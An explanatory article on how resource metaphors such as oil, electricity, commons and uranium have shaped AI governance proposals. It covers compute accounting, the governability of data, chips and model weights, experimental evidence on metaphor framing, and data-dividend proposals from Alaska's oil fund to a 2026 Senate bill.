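# How resource metaphors for data and compute have shaped AI governance proposals

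## Data, compute and the properties that decide how a resource can be governed

A resource metaphor describes data, computing power or artificial intelligence (AI) itself as a familiar resource, such as oil, electricity, a commons or uranium. Such metaphors are common in debates about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI systems. Each metaphor leads people to expect different rules: royalties and antitrust cases for oil, regulated prices for electricity, stewardship by the people who share it for a commons, and inspections for uranium.

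A rule borrowed from one resource works for another only if both share the properties that made the rule work. Governments can ration petrol because a litre in one car's tank cannot also be in another's, but they could not ration a song that way because people can copy it. Judging the metaphors therefore requires some knowledge of what goes into an AI model and what happens when people use, copy or try to withhold each ingredient.

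### From data and chips to a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI. Data is the text, images, records and other material that a model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures that determine the model's structure and how it learns. Compute is the computing power used to run those procedures, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

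The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a number that sets its strength. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. At the start of training they are close to random, so the output is nonsense. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a file of numbers that predicts text well. That file is, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone who has it and fairly standard software can run it without the training data or the chips that processed that data.

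This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less compute and more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

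Running a finished model is called inference. The chips pass a user's request through the model's weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. One answer takes little compute, but popular systems produce a great many. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates from 2021 and 2022 that put inference at 60% of machine-learning energy use at Google and about 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, as when a model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. A regulator who monitors only the big pre-training runs therefore sees less of what improves models than before.

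### Counting compute

The usual measure is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. For the language models in question, a rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the research group's database of AI models, explains where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two FLOP per connection. Working backward to find how each weight contributed to the error takes about four more, for a total of six. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the tokens count each time. If a model activates only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count.

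Meta's LLaMA 3-70B, released in 2024, has 70 billion parameters. JAX's tutorial *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* puts its training compute at 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, for a total of roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about two FLOP per parameter per token by the approximation in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. A thousand-token answer therefore takes around 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the training run used as much compute as about 45 billion such answers.

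A second formula, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out, starts from the hardware:

available compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI estimates that it is typically 30 to 50% for large training runs.

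Take the Rubin, a current chip. NVIDIA, the American company that designs it, lists a peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format and fits 40,000 of the chips into a 100-megawatt data centre. At 40% utilisation, one day's work is

40,000 × 4 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Such a site could repeat the LLaMA computation in about 27 hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked by President Trump, required developers to report training runs above that size. No publicly known model had reached it when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, the first was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and there will be around 30 by the start of 2027.

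These numbers are less reliable than they look. The same chip runs more than four times as fast in a less precise 8-bit format, which would cut the 18 days to about four, but Epoch AI counts an operation the same at either precision. A data centre's operators can count its compute well, but outsiders depend on what the operators disclose and often have to guess. Epoch AI rates an estimate "confident" if it is probably within a factor of three and "speculative" if it could be off by a factor of about 31. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is rated speculative because it rests on second-hand reports.

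### Seven properties

Resource policy depends heavily on two properties that economists use to classify goods. A good is rival if one person's use makes it unavailable to others, which is true of a sandwich but not of its recipe. A good is excludable if someone can practicably keep people out. A cinema can turn away people without tickets, whereas a town can hardly stop passers-by from watching its fireworks. Somebody has to decide who gets a rival good, and excludability creates a point at which somebody can charge for a good or refuse it.

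Depletion is easy to confuse with rivalry. A parking space is rival because two cars cannot occupy it at once, but parking does not use it up. Firewood is also rival, but it is used up when burned. Rules for conserving a resource, or for compensating people who lose it, therefore make sense for firewood but not for parking spaces.

Units of a resource are interchangeable when one will do as well as another, as with bags of sugar but not house keys. A tax or cap per unit requires units that are roughly alike and that an inspector can find. Some things are much easier to detect than others. A piano, for example, is much harder than a letter to bring into a block of flats unnoticed.

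The more concentrated the supply of a resource, the fewer suppliers a regulator has to deal with. If a village has one petrol station, a council that wants to limit fuel sales only has to deal with that station. A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain with so few suppliers that controlling them controls the whole chain. How much a refusal to supply achieves there depends on whether buyers have substitutes. If a shop stops selling butter, its customers can buy margarine, but a diabetic who cannot get insulin has no substitute. Refusal also gives buyers a reason to look for substitutes, so a policy that relies on their having none can lead them to find one.

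The other properties can change too. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (Paniagua, 2020) describes the view of the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom that excludability and rivalry are matters of degree and depend on technology and institutions as well as on the good itself. For example, anyone with an aerial could watch early television broadcasts until companies learned to scramble the signal and sell decoders.

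The table applies the seven properties to four older resources and three AI resources (data, chips and weights). The AI resources' scores on excludability, detection and concentration follow Sastry and colleagues. The other cells are rough judgements, and a specialist in any of these industries would dispute one or two.

| Resource | Rival | Excludable | Used up | Interchangeable | Easy to detect | Concentrated supply | Substitutes |
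|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Yes | High once out of the ground | Yes, for good | High within a grade | High: wells, tankers | Medium | Several, slow to adopt |
| Electricity | Yes, at any given moment | High, at the meter | No stock to run down | Very high | High: lines, meters | High for local wires, lower for generation | Few |
| Managed fishery | Yes | Medium: licences, patrols | Yes, but it renews if catches stay low | High within a species | Medium: boats more than catches | Low | Many other foods |
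| Enriched uranium | Yes | High | Yes, slowly | High at a given enrichment | Fairly high: large plants, radioactivity | High | Plutonium for weapons, other fuels for power |
| Data | No | Medium, low once public | No | Low | Low | Low | Partial: other sources, synthetic data |
| AI chips | Yes | High | No, but they age | Medium across generations | High in large clusters, low singly | High | Weak so far: older chips, better algorithms |
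| Model weights | No | Medium, almost none once released | No | Total between copies, low between models | Low | High for the best models | Other models |

### What copying changes

Data differs from oil in nearly all of these properties. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) points out that many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at the same time without using them up. Jones and Tonetti worry that firms afraid of being displaced will hoard data that others could have used at no loss to anyone, whereas the usual worry about a natural resource is that people will take too much of it. Firms can hoard data because, though never rival, it is sometimes excludable, meaning that others can be kept from using it. The Nuffield Foundation's *Value of data summary report* (2020) classes data that anyone can use as a public good, but not data behind a barrier.

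Data is also less uniform than oil. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, objects to studies that treat data as homogeneous, and a terabyte of security-camera footage plainly cannot replace a terabyte of medical scans. Nor are there deposits of data to survey. As Melamed (2021) observes in *From steam power to data power*, people produce data by what they do rather than finding it in the ground. Developers can also use algorithms or simulations to generate synthetic data.

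Chips behave much more like ordinary goods. A chip running one firm's computation is unavailable for another's, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging it. But computing does not use up the chip, so fuel is a poor comparison here too. Chip time is closer to electricity, because an unused hour cannot be saved for later. Compute is both a stock of machines and a flow of machine-hours. A policy can target the machines, as export controls do, or the hours, as limits on cloud rentals do.

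Training a model takes compute, which is rival, excludable and highly visible, but the resulting weights have none of those qualities in any lasting way. At two bytes per number, the weights of LLaMA 3-70B fill about 140 gigabytes. A single Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold all of them, even though training the model would occupy 40,000 such chips for a day. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on four chips.

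Theft shows the difference between chips and weights most clearly. An intruder using a company's chips loses access once the company notices, but keeps any weights already copied. Publishing weights is just as hard to reverse. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, and they warn that public weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the large training run. Keeping weights secret does not fully protect a model either. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, reproducing part of its ability without seeing its weights.

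Control over chips can still limit the scale on which people use copied model weights, because running a model requires chips and serving many users at once requires a data centre. It does little to stop a small group from running a few copies.

### Why governance researchers turned to compute

Sastry and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gave the argument its standard form. They argue first that compute matters, because the amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and using more had reliably improved performance. They also argue that governments can regulate compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. In their comparison, compute scores high on all four properties, while data, algorithms and finished models each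 score low on at least one. The same reasoning led them to compare compute with uranium.

Compute is governable in large part because a few companies dominate its supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, and in November 2026 it reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter. AI chips are also a small share of all chips, so rules for them need not affect phones or laptops. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

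Later work has largely adopted this argument. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats chips as the main physical form of AI development and bases its verification scheme on locating them, though it allows that the kinds of compute in use could change. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a different political conclusion from the same four properties. It argues that a cloud provider that can enforce an export control could also do the monitoring for a pool of compute governed by the people who use it.

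Compute may be easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, but attempts to govern it could still fail. Satellite images of a data centre do not show whether its machines are training a model or hosting websites, and a determined government could put the building underground. Training spread thinly over many sites would be harder to spot. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, and hardware keeps getting cheaper, so Sastry and colleagues expect some dangerous abilities to come within reach of chips that nobody controls. They advise building defences against these abilities while the strongest systems still need large, visible clusters.

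## How a metaphor can change policy, and how to tell whether it did

How apt a metaphor is doesn't determine whether it influences a law. A minister may call data the new oil when presenting a bill that the ministry's lawyers drafted before anyone made the comparison. How often people use a metaphor is therefore a poor measure of its effect on policy.

### Metaphors, analogies and precedents

A metaphor such as "data is the new oil" describes one thing as another and leaves the listener to work out what follows. An analogy spells out the comparison and draws a conclusion: oil companies pay landowners for the oil they extract, and people produce the data that AI companies use, so AI companies should pay people. An opponent can attack a particular step in that argument, for instance by pointing out that people still have their data after a company collects it.

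An institutional precedent is an existing body or rule that someone proposes to copy, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A government could borrow the IAEA's inspection procedures because they are well tested, even if it believed AI had little in common with uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) finds that authors use the nuclear comparison for several purposes that do not depend on the two technologies being similar.

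The three are hard to keep apart in practice. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), published by the Institute for Law & AI, surveys 55 descriptions of AI. It uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because people seem to process both in similar ways. Maas adds that calls for an IAEA or a CERN for AI often make a tacit comparison as well as propose an institution. The IAEA suggests a danger that needs inspectors, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, suggests an expensive project that countries should share.

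### Five stages, and the case of cyberspace

Maas draws on research in technology law to identify five stages at which a metaphor can make a difference. The first is innovation, when engineers and investors decide what to work on. In the early 2000s, enthusiasts who described the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In the 1950s, official Soviet philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines, and research on thinking machines suffered for decades.

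A metaphor can also affect who studies a technology. According to one account that Maas cites, lawyers engaged more productively with software because they could think of code as a kind of legal text. Metaphors can then affect the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines won attention by emphasizing the injuries, but similar appeals helped the campaign against "killer robots" less.

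Once officials are working on a policy, a metaphor can influence which remedies they consider. If they think of an AI system as a product, they will probably turn to product safety law, which can miss risks that arise during development. Maas gives four descriptions of data that point to different policies. Calling data oil suggests that it is a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, while calling it sunlight suggests that it is a resource to pool for the public good. Calling it a utility suggests that it needs public investment, and calling it labour suggests that the people who produce it have a claim to it.

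The last stage is legislation and litigation, where lawmakers and judges routinely reason by analogy. Plaintiffs suing the makers of image generators called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics of that description instead compared the models to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A judge who accepts the collage analogy is likely to see copying, while one who accepts the inspector analogy may see fair use or nothing that copyright covers.

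Maas's best-known case from internet policy is the word "cyberspace". For more than a decade, the US military described the internet and related systems as a domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this description expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and affected how international law has since applied to cyber operations. Maas also quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who observes that the name "Information Superhighway" implied national funding and federal regulation, whereas "World Wide Web" implied that the internet had grown by itself and that governments presumably could not regulate it.

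This history is plausible, but it does not settle whether the metaphor led the military to seek a role or the military already wanted one. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's argument, describes the same usage as strategic rhetoric that helped to justify the military's involvement. On that reading, the generals may have wanted the job first and then found a word that made it sound like military work. Nobody can rerun the period with a different word, but psychologists can run a similar test on a small scale.

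### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools.

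In a second experiment, with 253 adults recruited online, the two reports differed by only one word, and the gap was almost as large (71% against 54%). Only 3% of the students and 7% of the adults named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, and most of the students cited the statistics.

The experiments that found no effect help explain how the metaphor might work. In one, participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word, and the two groups' proposals did not differ. In two other experiments, participants chose which issue to investigate further. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group chose police or prisons, against 22% of the virus group, but when it closed the report, the groups did not differ significantly. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by guiding how people interpret what they read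 next. If so, a metaphor that introduces a subject matters more than one added at the end of a speech.

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), by the same researchers, reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies, even among those who could not remember the metaphor. But these studies had no neutral version and did not ask for people's views beforehand. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a neutral version, which called crime a "problem", and in two of its four experiments everyone ranked five policies before and after reading. It also included versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have kept the beast or the virus in readers' minds.

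They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. The first three had about 250 participants each and could have missed a small effect, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026. They scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two choices were enforcement measures. The average was 1.05 when crime was called a beast, 1.09 when it was called a virus and 1.10 when it was simply called a "problem". Reading about crime did increase support for enforcement. In the American experiment that measured views before and after reading, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, and the wording made no significant difference to the rise.

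Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch schemes with community outreach, had changed in meaning. People had earlier rated it slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated it closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it and combined part of the data from the 1,026-person experiment with a new experiment. Under the new classification, 34.0% of beast readers chose enforcement, against 29.6% of virus readers. Under the old one, virus readers in the same data favoured enforcement more. The new ratings justify the change, but the effect is fragile if reclassifying one answer reverses it.

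Their other new experiment avoids the problem. They asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61% of those who read about crime as a beast and 53% of those who read about it as a virus. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than political party, but in this experiment Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 percentage points and the two metaphor groups by 8.

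### The wider evidence on political metaphors

The crime experiments tested only two metaphors, the beast and the virus, on one topic. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies, with 34,783 participants in total, that compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one. That criterion excluded the 2011 crime experiments. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations in the direction the metaphor implied. A randomly chosen reader of the metaphorical version would favour the metaphor's position more than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

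The average combines two kinds of study with different results. The effect was only 0.04 in studies that varied metaphorical words, such as "battle" or "attack" for politics. It was 0.22 in studies that varied a broader metaphorical idea, such as an election as a contest of strategy, which news coverage can convey with or without military vocabulary. But an article about campaign tactics also contains different information from one about the candidates' policies, so part of the larger effect may come from the information rather than the metaphor.

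The true figures may be even lower, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The average effect was also higher in journal articles (0.13) than in dissertations, conference papers and books (0.05), although this difference could be due to chance. Brugman and colleagues found clearer effects on beliefs than on attitudes, and no reliable effect on what people intended to do. None of the studies measured actual political behaviour.

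These results suggest that a passing reference to "the new oil" has very little effect on a reader's policy views. A white paper organised around reserves, extraction and royalties might have more, because that framing would also affect which facts the paper includes.

### What experiments on AI have tested

Research on how descriptions of AI affect people has focused on language that makes AI sound human. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same about "the mechanisms behind them". A parallel pair of texts covered recommendation systems.

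The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. One passage likened the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons, but the articles contained much else, so the experiment cannot show whether that comparison mattered.

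Hou and colleagues asked people about their perceptions of AI, not their policy preferences. No published experiment appears to vary a metaphor for data or compute and then measure support for a policy. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, finds mostly catalogues and critiques of metaphors, and lists economic metaphors among the gaps. It notes that nobody has properly analysed what it means to call AI a bubble rather than an infrastructure or a utility.

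The results of such a study may differ from those of the crime experiments. Steen and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a metaphor influences people only when they need it to understand the subject. Most people understand crime, but few have thought about who should control AI chips, so a comparison with uranium might affect them more. But it might affect the people who draft chip policy less, because they know the subject well and have colleagues who will challenge a bad comparison.

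Lawmakers fall somewhere in between. The most relevant evidence is an experiment with US state legislators, described in Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), in which narratives about AI persuaded legislators as much as expert information did. A narrative is not a metaphor, but the finding is some reason to doubt that legislators attend only to technical detail.

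### Metaphors chosen to sell a policy

People often choose a metaphor because it supports a policy they already want, which reverses the direction of influence described so far. Social media firms have resisted the name "media companies" and called themselves "technology companies", and Maas points out that such labels can determine which regulations apply. The plaintiffs who called image generators collage tools wanted to win a copyright case. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favours controls on chip exports, and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, who sells the chips, disagree about nuclear comparisons, and each takes the side that suits a position he already holds.

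Some people choose metaphors professionally. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, cites political consultants such as Frank Luntz, who have written about the power of metaphor and used it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how researchers used interviews, group discussions and survey experiments to develop recommendations for communicating about AI, with the stated aim of changing public discourse. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) objects that current metaphors stress competition at the expense of cooperation, and asks whether new ones could help people express more ambitious visions.

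A metaphor chosen for advocacy may win votes for a proposal without having shaped its content. It may also outlast the campaign, if officials who were not part of the original argument take it literally and write the next set of rules to match. Shaping a proposal and helping it pass are separate kinds of influence, so evidence that a metaphor did one does not show that it did the other.

### The influence test

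Scholars who study metaphors in policy documents often infer effects from the texts alone. Stone warns that they define "frame" inconsistently and sometimes rely on experiments from other fields to support claims about influence. The metaphors they examine may also be atypical. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, finds that researchers who analyse political texts tend to study more negative and extreme metaphors than researchers who measure people's responses.

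Four questions help to establish whether a metaphor shaped a particular proposal or only decorated it:

1. Does the proposal, or the people who drafted it, invoke the metaphor?
2. Does it copy a mechanism from the source resource, meaning the familiar thing in the comparison?
3. Did the metaphor come before the proposal?
4. Would interests or existing law have produced the proposal anyway?

The first question is the easiest to answer, but its answer is the weakest evidence, because a speechwriter can add a metaphor to any proposal. A metaphor may also have influenced people who never mention it. If the crime experiments are right, people can be swayed by a metaphor without noticing it, so they would not mention it when explaining their decision.

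A proposal gives better evidence of a metaphor's influence when it copies a specific mechanism, such as a royalty on each barrel, a commission that sets electricity prices or an inspector's right to count nuclear material. General aims like fairness or safety do not qualify, because people pursue them for every resource. The strongest evidence is a borrowed mechanism that fits badly. Anyone who knows that chips are scarce and easy to count could think of registering them without comparing them to uranium. But if a government taxed data by the terabyte, as though it were as uniform as crude oil, the choice would be hard to explain without the metaphor.

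Dates can rule out a metaphor's influence more easily than they can establish it. If a draft existed before anyone used the metaphor, the metaphor did not inspire it. But a metaphor that has circulated for decades predates almost every current proposal, including those it did not influence.

The fourth question is the hardest, because answering it requires working out what would have happened without the metaphor. One way is to compare governments that have similar interests and laws but describe the resource differently. If they adopt the same rule, the metaphor was probably unnecessary. Another is to look at who gains from the rule. Interests alone can explain why a chip company opposes export controls, or why a rival country's defence ministry supports them.

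A proposal that only invokes a metaphor fails the test. If it also copies a mechanism and came after the metaphor, the metaphor may have influenced it, and the case is strong if nothing else explains the choice of mechanism. Reasonable people will still disagree about particular proposals, because ruling out other explanations is always partly a guess. The test also misses policies that nobody proposed because the prevailing metaphor kept people from thinking of them.

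The evidence that a metaphor shaped US Cyber Command is mixed. The military constantly called cyberspace a domain, and did so before it set up the command. It also copied an existing structure, since it already organised its forces around land, sea and air. But adversaries were attacking its computer networks, so it would have needed some organisation to defend them whatever it called the internet. The metaphor explains the form Cyber Command took better than it explains the decision to create something of the kind.

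## Data as oil: ownership, payment and antitrust

"Data is the new oil" is probably the best-known resource metaphor, but the people who use it disagree about which policies it supports. Some want companies to pay people for their data, some want the whole public to share the revenue, and others want to restrain the companies that hold the most data. The man who coined the phrase was making the narrower point that data takes work to make useful.

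### From refining to monopoly

In 2006 the British mathematician Clive Humby gave a speech called "Data is the new oil" to a conference of American advertisers, according to *Data as a commodity*, a page by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Humby had co-founded dunnhumby, which analysed purchases for Tesco's Clubcard loyalty scheme. He meant that data, like oil, has to be refined before it is useful, according to *Clive Humby*, a University of Sheffield staff profile. A supermarket's till records, for example, are of little use until someone works out from them which shoppers have just had a baby. The comparison was also good advertising for Humby, since he sold this kind of analysis.

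By 2013, people who compared data to oil had largely stopped mentioning refining. *Big Data Is Not the New Oil* (Durusau, 2013) reposted Jer Thorp's complaint that advertising executives kept calling data the new oil because the comparison made it easy to equate big data with big oil and big profits.

Four years later The Economist's *The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* (2017) added monopoly to the comparison. It recalled that regulators had restrained the companies that controlled oil a century earlier, and it described similar worries about Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. Although it used the oil comparison to introduce the problem, it rejected a break-up like Standard Oil's, on the grounds that size is not a crime and that consumers had benefited. It called instead for new antitrust rules, because competition law from the age of oil looked outdated.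 The BBC's *Is Data the New Oil?* half-jokingly took the magazine's attention as a sign that the phrase had caught on among policymakers.

### The landowner's claim

The argument for paying people for their data assumes that landowners are entitled to payment when a company takes oil from their land, that people own the data about themselves in the same way, and that companies that collect this data are taking it. If all three assumptions are true, the companies owe people money.

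Landowners in Texas do have a claim to the oil under their land, though in most countries the state owns it. Ownership of data is harder to establish because much of it concerns several people at once. *Data Dignity*, a text by the campaign group RadicalxChange, points out that anyone who shares data also affects friends, family and community. Oil reservoirs cross property lines too, but most American oil states can make the owners run a field jointly and split the proceeds according to how much oil lies under each plot. There is no comparable way to measure each person's share of a family photograph or a group chat.

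ITIF's *Sorry, Data Is Not the New Oil* observes that people who "pay with data" to use a website still have that data afterwards. This also weakens the idea that companies take data. People may have lost some privacy, but how much depends on what the data reveals and who sees it, so a fair price for that loss would depend little on the number of records.

ITIF, a Washington think tank with technology companies among its funders, warns that the oil metaphor encourages bad regulation. It argues that lawmakers who think of personal data as oil under someone's land will pass strict privacy laws so that individuals can profit from it, and that these laws will reduce the benefits of sharing data. The economic reasoning is sound, but most reasons for privacy law, such as keeping a patient's diagnosis secret, have nothing to do with money.

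### Alaska's cheque

The argument for sharing data revenue starts from public ownership. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund holds $91 billion and that the 2026 dividend is $1,200, down from a peak of more than $3,200 in 2022. By analogy, if everyone helps to create data, everyone should get an equal part of what companies earn from it.

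Facebook co-founders Chris Hughes and Mark Zuckerberg both visited Alaska in 2017 to look at its oil dividend as a national model, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The next year Hughes called data "the common wealth" and proposed a fund much like Alaska's, according to Quartz (2018). This is strong evidence that the oil fund shaped the proposal. But Hughes was interested in a nationwide payment before he suggested financing it with data, so he may have used the metaphor to find money for a policy he already liked.

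In February 2019 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, announced that he had asked his staff to develop a "Data Dividend". Fox Business' *Google, Facebook may face 'data dividend' in California* quotes his reason, that "your data has value and it belongs to you". The proposal shares its name with Alaska's oil dividend, but Newsom's reason is a landowner's claim to individual property, which does not fit Alaska's model. Penn's School of Social Policy & Practice quotes its economist Ioana Marinescu, who had studied the Alaskan dividend, as saying that Alaskans all get the same amount because the oil belongs to them equally, but that if data belongs to individuals, somebody has to decide whose is worth more.

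The influence test barely applies to Newsom's idea, because he proposed no mechanism to examine. KQED reported that he gave no hint whether he meant a tax, a refund to users or something else. The idea of taxing technology companies also didn't depend on the comparison with oil, since the European Union and Spain had both proposed such taxes the year before.

Later proposals apply the comparison to AI. Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* (2023), by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, opens with Alaskans finding their oil cheques in the mail. According to RightsTech's *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Work Without Our Data* (2023), companies would pay a tiny fee, "by the word or pixel", for the output of any generative AI trained on public data, and the Commerce Department would divide the money equally among all residents. The proposal invokes the oil metaphor, copies Alaska's equal payment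 and came decades after Alaska's dividend. Like a royalty per barrel, the fee depends on quantity, which suits AI output badly because a word of legal boilerplate is charged the same as a word of medical advice. However, AI companies already billed customers by the token, so Raghavan and Schneier could have arrived at a fee per unit of output without the oil metaphor.

The largest proposal came in June 2026 from US Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is being built on "a public resource far more valuable than oil" and cited the oil funds of Alaska and Norway. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% yearly dividend could give every American more than $1,000.

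The oil comparison clearly influenced the payout, but it explains much less of the tax. Alaska charges companies for oil but does not take half their shares. Norway comes closer, since the state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but the state founded that company. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, defends the stock tax because it would raise a great deal of money and redistribute wealth, and neither reason depends on the comparison with oil. Sanders notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had also proposed public wealth funds with a stake in AI.

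### What one platform could pay

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a convenient test of how much a data dividend might be worth. Meta (2026) reported a profit of $22.8 billion for the last quarter of 2025. For the first nine months of 2026 the figure was $52.5 billion, according to Yang (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, a Chinese news report on the company's results. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, gives an average of 3.64 billion daily users. If Meta handed over its entire profit for those four quarters, each user would get

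$75.2 billion ÷ 3.64 billion users ≈ $20.67 a year,

or about $1.72 a month. The profit would have been higher without a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, but adding that back raises the payment only to about $23. Even Meta's entire revenue, before it paid a single engineer or electricity bill, would come to about $66 per user.

The sum is small mainly because so many people would share it. Alaska's fund is only about a fifth larger than Meta's yearly profit, but Alaska has roughly 740,000 residents, and Meta has almost 5,000 times as many users. Advertisers pay much more to reach Americans than most other people, so a dividend in proportion to revenue would give Americans several times the average, but still far less than an Alaskan's $1,200. Even $20.67 overstates the value of the data, because Meta's profit also comes from its software, its brand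 and the hours people spend looking at adverts.

Sanders reaches $1,000 by drawing on the companies' market value, which reflects the profits investors expect for decades to come, and by paying only Americans. A 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, more than four times Meta's profit. If the companies paid this dividend in cash, they would owe an equal amount to the private shareholders who held the other half. The fund could sell shares instead, but it would gradually shrink unless the share price kept rising.

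Payments for training text would be small for most people too. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train LLaMA 3-70B, someone who had published a million words, or about 1.3 million tokens, would receive about $87, and most people have published far less.

An average also doesn't show how data produces value. One person's shopping history predicts little until a company compares it with thousands of others. Meta would therefore lose almost nothing if a single user withheld data and kept looking at adverts, but the loss would be enormous if all its users did so. As a result, individual prices add up to much less than the data is worth as a whole. There is no general market price either. Antonio García Martínez, quoted in BulletinHealthcare (2019), observed that Amazon's purchase data is worth an immense fortune to Amazon but not necessarily to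 anyone else.

A group of researchers that formed in response to Newsom's speech concluded that California should stop trying to value each person's data. Their paper, the Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works*, treats data as a collective resource, "our data" instead of "my data". It proposes a tax on companies that depend heavily on data. According to the institute's announcement, the tax would rise with the number of users and exempt companies below a threshold. The paper takes its definitions from California's existing privacy law. The plan keeps the word "dividend" but replaces almost everything else that came from the oil metaphor.

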